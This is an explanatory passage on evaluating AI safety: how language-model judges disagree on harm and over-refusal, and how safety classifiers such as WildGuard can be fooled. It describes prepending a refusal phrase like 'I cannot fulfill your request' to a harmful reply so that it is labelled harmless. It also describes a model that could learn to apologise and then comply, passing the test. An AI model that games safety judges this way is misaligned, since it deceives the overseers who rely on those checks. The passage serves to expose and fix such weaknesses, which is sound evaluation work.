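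Language-model judges disagree too, mostly about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two of them score every reply. Across models, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful replies correlated at only 0.356. One judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to toxic prompts, and the other in 1.12%. They differed most over replies with disclaimers or indirect help. The paper's check against a human reader doesn't settle which judge was better. It reports that the reader agreed with one judge in 47 of 50 disputed cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50.

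Studies can also disagree about over-refusal. GPT-5 mini refused 25.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Jordan's test, which required two judges to agree, and 52.4% in Zhou and colleagues' test, which relied on one small classifier. Model settings may explain part of the gap, but rates from different studies are not interchangeable.

A judge may also rely on the same cues as the model under test. All four text classifiers that Karne tested were better at catching the harmful requests that Gemma refused than the ones it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 for the softest wording. One of them, Qwen3Guard, flagged 26% of the answered requests. When Karne altered its internal state to mimic blunter wording, without changing the text, it flagged all of them. A developer who lets such a classifier decide which test requests are harmful will exclude many of the harmful requests that the model answers.

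Refusal phrases can mislead classifiers that judge replies. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether additions such as an apology sway language models that judge safety, and concluded that the models are not robust to them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to training data. WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, learned from a dataset with 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. The dataset had no example of a reply that refuses and then helps anyway.

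Feng and colleagues added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful replies and changed nothing else. WildGuard had labeled only 67.4% of the original replies harmful. At least one of three such sentences changed the label to harmless for 37.7% of all the replies, more than half of those it had labeled correctly. Neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed the label for only 0.7%. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies, including explanations and offers of other help, hardly reacted to refusal phrases.

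The same sentences also made WildGuard relabel many replies as refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both to select the refusals they trained on and to score the political test, so a model that learned to apologise and then comply could have scored well. There is no sign that their model learned to do this, but their test could have missed it.

A developer can catch such replies by deleting the refusal phrase and judging what remains. For the lock assistant, the judge should check whether the reply contains a way into the property, which is easier to decide consistently than whether the reply is "safe". Two judges from different companies should do this without knowing which demonstrations were in the prompt. A person should then read the replies the judges disagree on, and a random sample of the rest in case both made the same mistake.
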